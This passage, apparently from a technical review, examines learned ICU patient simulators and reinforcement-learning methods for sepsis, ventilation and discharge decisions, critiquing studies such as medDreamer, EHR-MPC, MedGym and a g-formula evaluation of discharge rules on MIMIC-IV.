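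Li and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the patients in MIMIC-IV, always giving it the real history and having it predict the entries that came next. They sampled admissions, discharges and the start of organ support more often than chance, because routine measurements would otherwise have dominated the training. They then froze the network and used other patients to recalibrate its outputs. Ranges that should have contained 80% of readings three days ahead contained only 65.5% before recalibration and 81.4% after it. Different questions needed their own corrections, so the claim that one frozen model serves every question needs some qualification.

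At each step of a rollout, the program draws Anna's next event from the predicted rates, then a set of readings for that moment, and adds both to her history. The rollout ends when she dies or leaves the unit, after 14 days, or after 256 events. A few handwritten rules exclude impossible courses, such as taking a patient off a ventilator she is not on.

A conventional simulator, rather than the network, models the beds and staff. It runs a shared clock, updates every patient once an hour and turns their events into tasks. An admission requires a bed, and starting ventilation requires a nurse, a senior physician and a junior doctor for 5 to 15 minutes each. If all the senior physicians are busy, the simulator adds the ventilation to the patient's history only after one of them has dealt with it, so a queue can change the rest of the patient's simulated course. Li and colleagues took the task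 durations from published ranges because MIMIC-IV has no data on queues or staff schedules.

Ideally, the results would not depend on how often the simulator queries the model. When the researchers switched the interval from an hour to 30 minutes or two hours, the average wait for staff changed by less than half a minute, but simulated mortality shifted.

### Accuracy for individuals and for the whole unit

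The first tests used predictions made directly from real histories, without rollouts, for 1,024 held-out records per task.

| Prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Death in hospital, predicted at hospital admission | 0.937 |
| ICU admission within 30 days, predicted at hospital admission | 0.881 |
| Death in the ICU, predicted at ICU admission | 0.797 |
| Death in the ICU, predicted 24 hours later | 0.874 |
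| Return to the ICU within 30 days, predicted at ICU discharge | 0.814 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days, predicted at hospital discharge | 0.682 |

The model predicts ICU deaths poorly from data available at admission. By one standard measure of error, it did slightly worse than predicting the average death rate for every patient. Renc and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.927 for ETHOS on a similar task, although with different test patients. A day of ICU data improves the model's predictions considerably. Like Heo and colleagues' score, the figure for returns to the ICU is limited because the test includes only patients whom doctors had already decided to discharge.

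Li and colleagues then generated 16 rollouts from ICU admission for each of 670 held-out patients. The mean stay, counted up to day 14, was 2.92 days in the rollouts and 2.80 days in reality. Some events, such as the start of ventilation, occurred too often in the rollouts.

For comparison, the researchers built two compact models with only five states: no organ support, support for either breathing or circulation, support for both, discharge, and death. The Markov model used the patient's current state and the time since admission. The semi-Markov model also used the time already spent in the current state. On 256 held-out stays, the researchers compared each model's hourly predictions of the share of patients in each state with the actual shares. The average error was 1.58% for the learned model, 1.53% for the Markov model and 1.24% for the semi-Markov model. A hospital that only wants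 to predict how many patients will need each level of support would therefore do slightly better with a compact model, which is a table of counts that staff could also check by hand.

A model can get such totals right and still be wrong about individuals. Suppose half the patients in a state have a 30% chance of recovering and the other half have a 50% chance. A compact model that gives all of them a 40% chance will predict the right number of recoveries but the wrong probability for every patient. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple linear case. Models with and without history both reproduced the population correctly, but the model with history made smaller errors for individuals.

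Results on the timing of organ support hint that a patient's history helps prediction. When repeated starts of support were counted along with first starts, the learned model's distribution of times had the smallest error, 3.86 hours against 5.41 for the semi-Markov model. For first starts alone, the semi-Markov model was more accurate, with an error of 1.80 hours against 8.13 for the learned model.

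### Two routes to the same state

Li and colleagues also tested how the models handle a patient's history. They found 404 pairs of held-out patients who had just entered the same state, support for one organ system, at the same hour of their stay. One patient in each pair had previously needed no support and was getting worse, while the other had just stepped down from support for both systems and was getting better. Over the next 24 hours, the worsening patients were 6.7 percentage points less likely to come off support altogether. The learned model predicted a difference of 6.4 points. Both compact models predicted no difference, because their inputs don't distinguish the two patients.

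The close match is partly luck. With 404 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the real difference runs from 0.25 to 12.87 points, so a prediction of 2 or 11 points would also have been compatible with the data. The model was less accurate about the work these patients create. Each worsening patient actually generated 2.31 fewer support-related requests for staff than the improving patient in the same pair, mainly because staff had less treatment to adjust or stop. The model underestimated this difference, putting it at 0.95.

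The compact models in this test were also very small. A designer could fix this failure by splitting one state in two, according to whether the patient arrived from above or below. Lejarza and colleagues' 400 states, which reflect about thirty measurements, might well have separated some of the pairs without that change. Li and colleagues accept that a designer can add the direction of entry, but reply that somebody has to think of it first, whereas the learned model reproduced the difference without any input marking the direction. This is a good argument for learning from whole histories, but the researchers tested only one historical factor, which they chose themselves. Other factors may matter just as much to a discharge decision, and the model may have missed them.

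### Staffing and discharge in the simulated unit

Li and colleagues used the same frozen model to answer questions in three scenarios, which varied the number of beds, the order in which staff handle tasks, and the capacity for transfers out of the unit. In the staffing scenario, they simulated a week with 128 patients under two rules, "urgent tasks first" and "first come, first served", then repeated the comparison using the same patients' real courses instead of the model's rollouts. At the lowest staffing level, putting urgent tasks first cut the total time those tasks spent waiting by 15.8 hours per patient with simulated courses and 15.0 hours with real ones, so errors in the rollouts made little difference to this choice between rules. A similar replay could not settle a choice between discharge policies, because the records don't show what would have happened if a patient had left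 a day earlier.

In the discharge scenario, 64 patients arrive at a 24-bed unit, one every two and a half hours. When a rollout reaches a live discharge, the patient joins a queue for transfer to the ward and keeps the ICU bed until the four-hour transfer is complete. If she needs new organ support while waiting, the simulator cancels the transfer request. Li and colleagues varied the number of simultaneous transfers allowed.

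| Model | Hours from discharge decision to free bed, one transfer at a time | Patients admitted, one transfer at a time | Patients admitted, up to four at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 6.45 | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Markov | 10.01 | 86.3% | 93.9% |
| Semi-Markov | 12.56 | 87.7% | 96.3% |

With four transfers at a time, the delay falls to about four hours in all three models. Li and colleagues emphasise that the direction of the effect is the same in every model, but this is to be expected, since extra transfer capacity ought to shorten a queue for transfers. A hospital manager would need to know the size of the effect, which differs between models. The extra capacity would let the unit admit almost nine more patients in every hundred in the semi-Markov model, but fewer than two in the learned model. Simulated stays are longer in the learned model, which probably explains much of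 the gap. MIMIC-IV has no data on queues that could show which estimate is closer to the truth.

In a rollout, the model generates discharge like any other event, at roughly the rate at which doctors in Boston discharged patients with similar histories, so the scenario does not optimise who is discharged. If those doctors kept patients like Anna a day too long, simulated patients like her will also stay a day too long. Epidemiologists use the term "natural course" for a simulation in which the model imitates the clinicians' policy. To compare discharge policies, a researcher would have to replace the generated discharges with those chosen by a rule, and rely on forecasts for patients whom doctors would have treated differently. Li and colleagues do not attempt this, and they acknowledge that their model learns associations under past care rather than causal effects.

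## How a policy is optimised inside a learned simulator

A learned simulator has too many states for a computer to list them and find the best action for each, as it can with a compact model. In the model by Li and colleagues, each of 64 variables can fall into any of ten bands, so a single moment has up to $10^{64}$ possible sets of readings, and the forecast also depends on everything that came before. The Bellman equation still holds if "state" means the patient's full history, but no algorithm can solve it for every history.

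The sum over next states therefore becomes an average over rollouts. To estimate a policy's expected cost for Anna, a program simulates her stay many times under that policy and averages the results. If her risk of an unsuccessful discharge in the simulator is 12%, an estimate from 50 rollouts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.12\times 0.88/50}$, or 4.6 percentage points. In the earlier example, a difference of one point was enough to reverse the advice. Cutting the standard error to half a point takes about 4,200 rollouts, but more rollouts do not reduce any error in the simulator itself.

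The computer also uses the best policy it can find, which may not be the optimal one. One way to find a policy is to train a second neural network that takes a patient's history and outputs a probability for each action. After each batch of rollouts, the computer adjusts this network so that actions with good results become more likely. This is reinforcement learning with simulated patients in place of real ones. The alternative is to train no policy and instead simulate each available action for the current patient whenever a decision is due.

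In both cases the computer, not the imitated doctors, chooses the actions, and it will try anything that improves the score. It may send a simulated patient to the ward an hour after she came off the ventilator, or keep one with perfect readings in intensive care for three weeks. A table of counts has an empty cell for a decision that no doctor made, but a neural network produces a forecast for any input, including patient courses unlike any in the records. Chang and Kuo, in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, stay closer to the data by building their simulator from the recorded transitions of similar patients. *Medical world models* (2026), a review, notes that a learned simulator reduces the need for unsafe exploration on patients, but a wrong one can amplify the biases in the records.

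As of 6 December 2026, searches of PubMed, preprints and the web had found no study that trains a discharge policy inside a learned generative simulator. The closest work is on drug treatment for sepsis, ventilator settings and weaning from heart pumps, and it applies to discharge only by analogy.

### medDreamer

*medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) trained policies for two treatments. For sepsis, the policy chooses doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The data cover 21,233 patients in MIMIC-IV, from 24 hours before diagnosis to 48 hours after. For ventilation, the policy chooses the oxygen concentration, the size of each breath and the pressure left in the lungs between breaths. The data come from 21,595 patients in eICU, a multi-hospital database. *medDreamer* excluded sepsis patients with more than one ICU stay. A discharge study could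 not do this, because it would lose the readmissions.

medDreamer does not generate whole records. It compresses a patient's condition into a latent state, a list of numbers with no fixed clinical meaning, and simulates how that list changes. Two networks produce the state:

$$s_t\sim q(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t),\qquad \hat s_t\sim p(\hat s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

Here $a_{t-1}$ is the last treatment and $o_t$ the new set of measurements. The network $q$ updates the state using those measurements, while $p$ predicts the new state without them. Training reduces the difference between the two results, so that $p$ can later generate what Xu and colleagues call imagined courses on its own. Other networks use the latent state to predict the reward, whether the course continues, and the patient's measurements. The input also records which measurements are missing and for how long, since doctors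 tend to order more tests for patients who worry them.

The policy receives a reward at each step and another at the end. For sepsis patients, the step reward depends on changes in the SOFA score, which measures organ dysfunction, and in lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. For ventilated patients, the step reward is high when oxygen saturation is between 94% and 98% and mean blood pressure is between 70 and 80 mmHg. The final reward is a fixed bonus if the patient survives or an equal penalty if the patient dies.

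Xu and colleagues trained the simulator first and the policy afterwards. The policy training uses an "actor", which chooses treatments, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow. In the first phase, each training course consists of 50 steps from a real record, with the doctors' actual treatments, and then 10 imagined steps in which the actor chooses. In the second phase, the model starts from a patient's state and imagines 15 steps, and training uses only those. The target for each step is

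$$R_t=\hat r_t+\gamma_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_t+\lambda R_{t+1}\big)$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, $v_t$ is the critic's estimate, $\gamma_t$ discounts later rewards and $\lambda$ sets how far to trust the imagined steps over the critic. At the last imagined step, the critic's estimate replaces everything that would have followed, which may include the patient's death or survival. In the second phase, then, the policy learns entirely from the outputs of other networks.

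The study compared medDreamer with the clinicians' policy, three methods that learn a policy directly from records, and three that use a simulator, including DreamerV3, the general-purpose system on which medDreamer builds.

| Policy | Sepsis: estimated mortality within 90 days | Ventilation: estimated mortality in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' policy | 23.44% | 18.27% |
| Best policy learned directly from records | 17.77% | 13.78% |
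| DreamerV3 | 15.37% | 13.96% |
| medDreamer | 14.25% | 12.44% |

The sepsis figure is an estimate, because no patients were treated under the new policy. It implies that changing fluid and vasopressor doses would save about nine lives per hundred patients, which would be an enormous effect. Xu and colleagues first plotted how mortality among recorded patients fell as the expected reward rose. They then averaged the expected reward of the new policy's actions and read the matching mortality off the plot. If the critic overestimates the reward of those actions, the estimated mortality will be too low.

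The reporting also contains errors. The summary gives the reduction for sepsis as 11.19 points, but the results imply 9.19. The 95% confidence interval printed beside the estimate of 14.25% starts at 14.6%, so it excludes the estimate.

The results of off-policy evaluation are more mixed. One standard method, weighted importance sampling, averages the rewards of real patients, giving more weight to those whose doctors acted as the new policy would. On this measure medDreamer scored 9.25 for sepsis, above the clinicians' policy at 4.87 but below all three methods that learn directly from records, the best of which scored 10.42. It came first on two variants of the measure that Xu and colleagues consider more stable. For ventilation it came first on all three measures. But a policy that chose ventilation treatments at random scored 9.93 by weighted importance sampling, more than any of the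 policies learned directly from records (7.09 to 7.85). Two of those three policies had appeared far safer than doctors by the mortality method, so at least one of the two methods must be badly wrong for those policies.

The most informative experiment trained the policy on one phase at a time. One of the stabler off-policy scores for sepsis fell from 0.27 to 0.19 with the first phase alone, but stayed at 0.27 with the second alone. The first phase, which uses some real data, is supposed to keep the policy close to clinical practice, yet it added nothing by this measure. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the imagined courses are good, but the measure may equally be too crude to detect what the real data contribute. Longer imagined stretches in the first phase did not raise the score, which was 0.27 with 10 imagined steps, 0.22 with 30 and 0.24 with 50. The researchers suspect that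 long imagined courses drift away from real physiology.

### EHR-MPC

*EHR-MPC* (Pickard, Qi and colleagues, 2026) borrows from model predictive control, which engineers use to run chemical plants, and trains no policy network. The controller simulates several possible courses of action, takes the first step of the best one, observes what happens, and plans again.

The simulator is a transformer of the same type as ETHOS, which predicts a patient's record one token at a time. Pickard and colleagues trained it on 36,930 ICU patients, with and without sepsis, treated since 2022 at eight hospitals in the Mass General Brigham health system. The planner has four options at each decision: a vasopressor, an antibiotic, a steroid, or none of these. For each option, the planner inserts the matching treatment token into the patient's record and lets the model continue the record until it has produced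 six tokens that each mark four hours. A separate small network then uses the model's internal summary of that simulated day to predict either the change in SOFA score or the risk of death. The planner recommends the option with the best prediction and repeats the process when real data for the next period arrive.

In symbols, the chosen action is

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat x)\mid x,\,a\big]$$

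where $x$ is the record so far, $\hat x$ a simulated continuation after action $a$, and $R$ the score. The formula calls for an average over many possible continuations. The implementation generates only one per option, by always taking the likeliest next token. A complication with a 30% chance of coming next will never appear in such a course if some other entry has a 40% chance. The small network does output a probability of death at the end, which restores a little of the missing uncertainty, but rare disasters are exactly what a discharge planner would need to simulate.

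The model can also use at most 512 tokens at a time, while the median patient's record has 20,232. Pickard and colleagues combine summaries of successive stretches of the record to predict outcomes, but each generated token depends on at most the previous 512. The model therefore generates a patient's future from a small fraction of their history, although the main argument for learned simulators is that they use all of it.

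The main advantage of this design is that the goal is separate from the simulator. A doctor who cares more about organ function than about the risk of death in a particular case can change the score without retraining the large model. A policy network like medDreamer's is trained for a specific reward, so it would need retraining. The drawback is that each recommendation takes seconds to minutes to compute, but this hardly matters for decisions that doctors make over hours or days.

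For comparison, Pickard and colleagues trained Q-networks, which learn from records how much reward to expect after each action in each situation. They evaluated all the policies on sepsis patients. In off-policy estimates, EHR-MPC and the Q-networks both scored higher than the clinicians' policy, with no clear difference between the two. In simulation, where each policy chose a treatment once a day, EHR-MPC did consistently better than the Q-networks on SOFA and mortality.

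EHR-MPC's better result in simulation is weak evidence, because it chose its actions by searching the same model that then scored them. Its advantage survived when the planner used a checkpoint from earlier in that model's training, but the checkpoint is hardly independent of the model that did the scoring. The tie in off-policy evaluation is more trustworthy in one respect, because it relies on real outcomes. However, off-policy estimates become unreliable when a policy departs from what doctors did, and EHR-MPC's recommendations differed more from the doctors' than the Q-network's did.

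Pickard and colleagues also report that, when the goal was lower mortality, EHR-MPC recommended steroids more often than doctors gave them, while the Q-network recommended them less often. Randomised trials suggest that steroids probably reduce deaths from sepsis, so the best outside evidence available supports EHR-MPC's greater use of steroids. However, the model also predicted ever lower mortality as the researchers inserted implausibly many steroid tokens, so it may have favoured steroids for a poor reason.

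### Language-model agents and MedGym

A language model can also consult a simulator before it recommends a treatment. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes several doses of fluid and vasopressor, gets a forecast for each from a learned sepsis simulator, and then chooses one. Wu and colleagues first gave the simulator to three off-the-shelf language models, all since superseded. One off-policy estimate of policy value rose from 6.13 to 7.61 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 8.32 to 8.78 for o3, but fell from 8.17 to 4.05 for Gemini 3 Flash. They found that such models may choose treatments that improve the next few readings but harm the patient later. They then trained a small language model in three stages, ending with reinforcement learning inside the simulator. On 725 past cases, its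 estimated value was 10.01, compared with 5.06 for the doctors, and 0.22% of its doses were dangerously high or low, compared with 0.54% of theirs. This safety result is more convincing than the agent's high score for following guidelines, because training rewarded following guidelines but did not use the safety measure.

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built *MedGym*, a set of simulated patients on which researchers can compare training methods. They fitted a separate simulator to each of 770 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, combining simplified equations of physiology with a neural network that corrects them. They trained policies in three kinds of simulator: the patient's own, one based on a group of similar patients, and one based on the whole population. They then scored every policy in the simulators of 70 patients whom they had left out of the group and population models. With decisions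 at fixed intervals, the average SOFA score after 96 hours was 5.63 for individual policies, 6.61 for group policies and 7.34 for population policies.

The gap of 1.7 points probably reflects some benefit from tailoring treatment to a patient, but it also arises because the individual policies were trained in the same simulators used to score them. A hospital could not reproduce that advantage, because Wang and colleagues fitted each individual simulator to the patient's complete recorded course. The population policies were tested more realistically, on patients who behaved differently from the training simulator. A better SOFA score did not always mean safer treatment. When the policies could also choose the time between decisions, group policies achieved lower SOFA scores than population policies but kept lactate in the safe range for slightly less of the time (88.4% against 89.4%).

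### A training loop for discharge

The same methods can be adapted to discharge. The loop below uses the 12-hour steps and costs of Lejarza and colleagues. Like the simulations by Simha and colleagues, it also uses a separate model of what happens after discharge. Both the simulator and the post-discharge model are trained beforehand and stay fixed.

1. Draw a real patient's history, up to some point in the ICU stay, from the training records.
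2. Give the history to the policy network, which outputs a probability of discharge. Draw "keep" or "discharge" with that probability.
3. After "keep", add the cost of a half-day and simulate the next 12 hours in the unit. If the patient dies, add the penalty for a death and end the rollout. Otherwise, add the new readings to the history and go back to step 2.
4. After "discharge", give the history to the post-discharge model, which outputs the probability of readmission or death within 30 days. Add this probability times the penalty for an unsuccessful discharge, and end the rollout.
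5. After many rollouts, adjust the policy network so that decisions with below-average costs become more likely. Repeat until the average cost stops falling.

For a patient who leaves after $N$ half-days with history $h_N$, the total cost is $C=cN+L\,q(h_N)$, where $c$ is the cost of a half-day, $L$ the penalty for an unsuccessful discharge and $q$ the post-discharge model. For a patient who dies in the unit it is $C=cN+M$, where $M$ is the penalty for a death. Step 5 can then use the same basic rule that trains medDreamer's actor:

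$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,(C-b)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy network, $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ is the probability it gave decision $a_t$, $b$ is the average cost for comparable patients, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. If a rollout's cost is above $b$, the update makes its decisions less likely.

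Suppose the untrained policy discharges Anna half the time. With the penalties from the earlier example, the rollouts that discharge her at once have a penalty of 4.8 and those that keep her average about 4.5, so the update shifts the policy towards keeping her. Step 4 uses the predicted probability because a simulated success or failure would be far noisier. Each discharge would then have a penalty of either 0 or 40, and the average over 500 discharges would have a standard error of 0.58, almost twice the difference of roughly 0.3 between discharging her and keeping her.

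Small choices in the scoring can produce bad policies even if the simulator is perfect. If a death in the unit carries a smaller penalty than a death on the ward, the policy can reduce its total penalty by keeping dying patients in the unit, as it could in Lejarza and colleagues' model. A limit on the length of rollouts creates a similar loophole. Li and colleagues end theirs after 14 days, or 28 half-days. If no further penalty is added at that point, keeping a patient to the limit incurs a penalty of 28. Discharging a patient with a 75% risk of failure incurs 30, so the policy would keep that patient until the rollout ended.

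The policy must also decide without knowing how the rollout will end. A program that generated a thousand courses for Anna and picked the best discharge time in each would be using hindsight. In courses where she was about to get worse, it would discharge her just beforehand, for a penalty of 4.8, and it would keep her only where she soon became stable. With the numbers from the example, this would lower her expected penalty from 4.5 to about 3.4, which no doctor could achieve. The policy network avoids this mistake because its only input is the history up to the moment of decision.

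### Why the loop needs two models

Detailed recording stops at discharge, so a simulator that continued past that point would have to generate ward readings that nobody took. Simha and colleagues therefore use one model for death in the unit and another for death after discharge. They also regard the two as different outcomes. The same readings can carry a different risk on the ward, where a patient who deteriorates at night may not have a nurse close by, as they would in the unit.

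A single generative model could in principle cover both. EHR-MPC's token vocabulary includes administrative events such as discharge, so a program could insert a discharge token and have the model generate the rest of the record. But EHR-MPC's horizon is only 24 hours, and the outcome that matters for discharge may come weeks later. Li and colleagues' model can forecast over 30 days in a single step, but its readmission forecast counts only returns during the same hospital stay and stops counting when a patient dies. That forecast would have to be combined with one of deaths after discharge, or patients who died on the ward would count as successes.

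### Taking the discharge decision away from the simulator

At every hourly update, Li and colleagues' simulator first draws whether the patient dies or leaves alive, and it draws other events only if neither happens. A policy connected to this simulator without changes would seldom make the discharge decision. At the rates used earlier for Anna, 0.40 discharges and 0.02 deaths per day, the simulated doctors would send her to the ward within a week in 90% of rollouts.

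The program therefore has to block generated discharges while the policy keeps a patient in the ICU, and end the ICU rollout when the policy discharges the patient. This is easy to program. Li and colleagues do something similar in their transfer scenario, where a generated discharge is only a request. In a model that produces one token at a time, the program can block a discharge by setting the discharge token's probability to zero and rescaling the other probabilities.

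It is harder to know whether the forecasts remain valid when the policy blocks discharges. Blocking them while holding the death rate constant raises Anna's chance of dying in the unit within a week from 4.5% to 13.1%. Most of the rise occurs because she now spends the whole week in the unit and the lower figure excludes any death after discharge. But the calculation also assumes that a patient well enough to leave on day three would still face a 2% daily risk of death on day seven. The network would update that risk as her readings changed, but its training records include few patients who looked well and stayed anyway. Doctors usually had a reason for the long stays in those records. The network may therefore have learned to treat length of stay as a sign of illness, and would then predict a higher risk for Anna merely because the policy had kept her in the unit.

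The simulated history can also retain signs of the doctors' decision to discharge a patient. Before a discharge, staff often stop infusions and take measurements less frequently, and a simulator trained on their records will probably reproduce these preparations. A policy network could learn to discharge patients whenever it detects the preparations. It would then score well by copying the simulated doctors' decisions, but would give doctors no new guidance on when to discharge.

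These problems limit how much the sepsis and ventilation studies can show about discharge. Staff keep measuring a patient after a dose of fluid, so the records contain many examples of what followed, and a method that replans every day can correct a poor choice the next morning. Weaning from a ventilator or a heart pump is more like discharge because staff must also decide when to withdraw support, but they normally continue to monitor the patient and can restart the support. In the discharge loop, the post-discharge model reduces everything that happens after the patient leaves to one number, and the policy cannot correct a mistake later.

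## The case for testing given discharge rules instead of searching for the best

An optimiser in a simulator will consider any policy, including ones that no doctor has ever followed. Simha and colleagues instead begin with a few rules that clinicians would recognise. They state the assumptions needed to evaluate such rules from past records, check whether the records contain enough patients whose treatment matched each rule, and estimate what would happen under each one. They describe their method as a first building block for a search for the best rule. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) also argues that researchers should check coverage and causal assumptions before they optimise a policy, instead of listing them as limitations afterwards.

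### Lessons from sepsis

This caution comes largely from work on sepsis. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained policies for fluids and vasopressors on MIMIC-III and found that the policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of those patients aggressively, and many had still died. The records had no comparable patients who went untreated, so the algorithm rated an option that doctors had rarely or never tried above treatments with known poor results.

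Off-policy evaluation may not catch such a mistake. Importance sampling gives each recorded patient the weight

$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_e$ is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\pi_b$ is the probability that doctors would. If the new policy always prescribes a single action, one disagreement at any point in the stay reduces the patient's weight to zero. Suppose the policy and the doctors agree on 70% of decisions, independently each time. Over 13 decisions, the average in this dataset, they would agree throughout for only 1% of patients.

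The real figure was similar. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had a weight above zero, and their stays were less than a third as long as the average stay. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action gave only 167 patients a weight above zero. One estimator ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, because the patients who had received neither were less ill to begin with.

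The learned policies were also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states with k-means, the algorithm that Lejarza and colleagues use, and repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. Agreement would be higher for discharge, which has two possible actions instead of 25, but a rule written in advance avoids the problem.

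Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, drew on this experience to give readers of such studies three questions. Did the algorithm have all the information that influenced the doctors? How many patients does the estimate really depend on? Will the policy behave as intended in future? They concluded that past records are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments. The guidelines explain why Simha and colleagues count matching patients before trusting an estimate, although they do not discuss discharge or require fixed rules.

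### The g-formula

Simha and colleagues evaluate each rule with the g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins published in 1986. The "g" stands for generalised treatment regimes, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). These include dynamic regimes, such as discharge policies, in which the next treatment depends on how the patient has responded so far.

For a single decision, the formula is

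$$P(\text{death under rule } g)=\sum_{\ell}P(\ell)\,P(\text{death}\mid \ell,\,g(\ell))$$

where $\ell$ is the patient's condition and $g(\ell)$ is the action that the rule prescribes. Suppose a unit has 500 stable and 500 unstable patients. Doctors discharge 450 of the stable ones, of whom 4% die, and 50 of the unstable ones, of whom 30% die. Among all discharged patients, 33 of 500 die, or 6.6%. A manager might conclude that discharging everyone would lead to 6.6% mortality. The g-formula instead weights the two risks by the make-up of the whole unit, which gives 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 30% = 17%.

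When decisions are repeated, Monday's choice to keep Anna in intensive care affects her readings on Tuesday, which then influence Tuesday's choice. *gfoRmula* (McGrath, Lin and colleagues, 2020) explains that ordinary regression cannot adjust properly for readings that both result from earlier treatment and influence later treatment. The g-formula can, but it then requires a sum over every possible history, so in practice a computer approximates the sum by simulation.

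Simha and colleagues first fitted regression models to the records. These predict 18 variables in each 12-hour period, the chances of death in the unit and after discharge, and the doctors' own discharge decisions. To test a rule, the program starts with a patient's initial condition. In each period it determines whether the patient dies, generates new readings if not, and applies the rule. It repeats these steps until the patient dies or is discharged. After a discharge, it uses the post-discharge model to predict whether the patient dies within 90 days of admission. The estimated mortality is the average over all simulated patients.

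This is a simulator that produces rollouts, like the learned ones, but its models are much simpler and a person chooses the policy. The standard software generates readings until the end of follow-up, so Simha and colleagues modified it to stop at discharge, when detailed recording ends.

Their solution assumes that a patient's ICU readings and the timing of discharge are enough to predict death on the ward. According to the appendix, the post-discharge model uses each reading's average over the whole stay. If so, a patient who was very ill on Monday and well by Friday gets the same predicted risk as one who went in the opposite direction. (The main text describes the inputs as the readings at discharge, which would avoid this.)

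The estimates also depend on the usual causal assumptions. There must be no unrecorded confounding, but this dataset did not record diagnoses or drugs. One patient's discharge must not affect another's outcome. Simha and colleagues consider this reasonable because the hospital has 77 ICU beds, but a rule that sent most patients to the wards within hours would surely affect care on those wards. Positivity must hold for every kind of patient the rule would produce, and the regression models must be approximately right.

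### Four simulations of the same hospital

Simha and colleagues used 82,480 ICU admissions of 60,616 patients in MIMIC-IV to simulate the natural course and three discharge rules. One rule discharges every surviving patient on day 3 and serves only as a benchmark. The strict rule is the 15-point checklist that a nurse named Knight wrote and McWilliams and colleagues had tested. The permissive rule, DS1, discharges every patient who has none of the danger signs on a short list.

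| Rule | Estimated 90-day mortality (95% interval) | Died in the ICU | Died after discharge | Median ICU stay | Mean ICU stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural course | 19.1% (18.4–21.5) | 6.2% | 12.9% | 2.0 days | 3.4 days |
| Everyone leaves on day 3 | 17.4% (16.7–20.1) | 5.2% | 12.2% | 3.0 days | 3.0 days |
| Permissive rule (DS1) | 18.0% (15.8–18.9) | 3.6% | 14.4% | 0.5 days | 1.8 days |
| Strict rule (Knight) | 86.0% (83.4–89.4) | 85.5% | 0.5% | 35.0 days | 40.6 days |

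The real 90-day mortality was 20.08%, which lies within the interval for the natural course. The simulated readings at discharge and at death also closely resembled the recorded ones. The match was less close inside the unit, where 7.4% of real patients died compared with 6.2% of simulated ones, and the real mean stay was about half a day longer. Most modellers would still be satisfied with how well the simulator reproduced past care.

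### The strict rule

In simulations by Simha and colleagues, a cautious discharge checklist raised mortality from 19% to 86%, which is implausible. They attribute the increase to prolonged exposure to the severity of illness in intensive care, but also say their estimates of ICU deaths look too extreme for long stays.

The second explanation is more convincing. Deaths in the unit rise from about 1.8 per 100 patient-days in the natural course to 2.1 under the strict rule. The rate should have fallen sharply, since the rule fills the unit with recovered patients whom doctors would have sent to the ward. Instead, the simulated patients keep dying at roughly the usual ICU rate for as long as they stay. At a constant risk of 2.1% per day, 85% of them would die within 90 days, which is almost exactly the simulated result.

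The positivity checks explain why the model had so little evidence to draw on. For each 12-hour period, Simha and colleagues took the patients whose care so far was compatible with the rule. They counted those for whom the doctors' next decision agreed with the rule (the match count) and calculated their share of the group (the coverage rate). Both dynamic rules appeared well supported overall, with more than 10,000 matches and coverage of about 0.6, but nearly all of those matches were decisions to keep a patient. When the researchers counted discharges separately, the strict rule had no matches, meaning that no patient in the data left when the rule would have discharged them.

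The checklist was meant to let nurses discharge the clear cases, and McWilliams and colleagues explain that a consultant could still discharge patients who failed it. The simulation instead blocked discharge for every patient who failed the checklist. One criterion is a normal creatinine level, so a patient with chronic kidney failure might never be allowed to leave. It is also unclear how the simulation applied the criteria for pain, sodium and potassium, which are missing from the list of simulated variables.

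### The permissive rule

DS1 is more dangerous because its result looks plausible. Its estimated mortality is 1.2 percentage points lower than under the natural course (95% interval 0.6 to 4.4 points lower), and the average stay is roughly half as long. A hospital that saw only these figures might want to adopt the rule.

The rule keeps patients in intensive care if they have very low oxygen levels, a mean arterial pressure below 50 mmHg, a heart rate above 160, severely abnormal blood chemistry or a score below 6 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (deeply unconscious) to 15 (fully awake). A patient in a coma with a score of 6 could therefore go to the ward. The rule also keeps patients on controlled ventilation, in which the machine does the breathing, but the published list omits assisted ventilation through a breathing tube. Because the data do not include drugs, a patient whose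 blood pressure is normal only because of a vasopressor infusion would pass the blood pressure check. Anna, who is awake and breathing for herself on day 3, would leave intensive care at once.

At least half of the simulated patients leave after the first 12 hours. Half of the cohort would be about 41,000 admissions, but the records contain only 3,476 discharges that match the rule in that period, and fewer than ten in each later period. For example, when a patient comes off controlled ventilation on the second day, DS1 may discharge them at the next opportunity, while doctors usually wait to see how they cope.

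The estimated outcomes for most of these early discharges are therefore extrapolated from a small group of patients whom doctors had judged fit to leave almost immediately. Among simulated patients who leave the unit alive, 13.8% die later in the natural course and 14.9% under DS1. Such a small difference is implausible when most patients are sent to the ward within half a day, and Simha and colleagues themselves say that the post-discharge estimates vary too little between rules.

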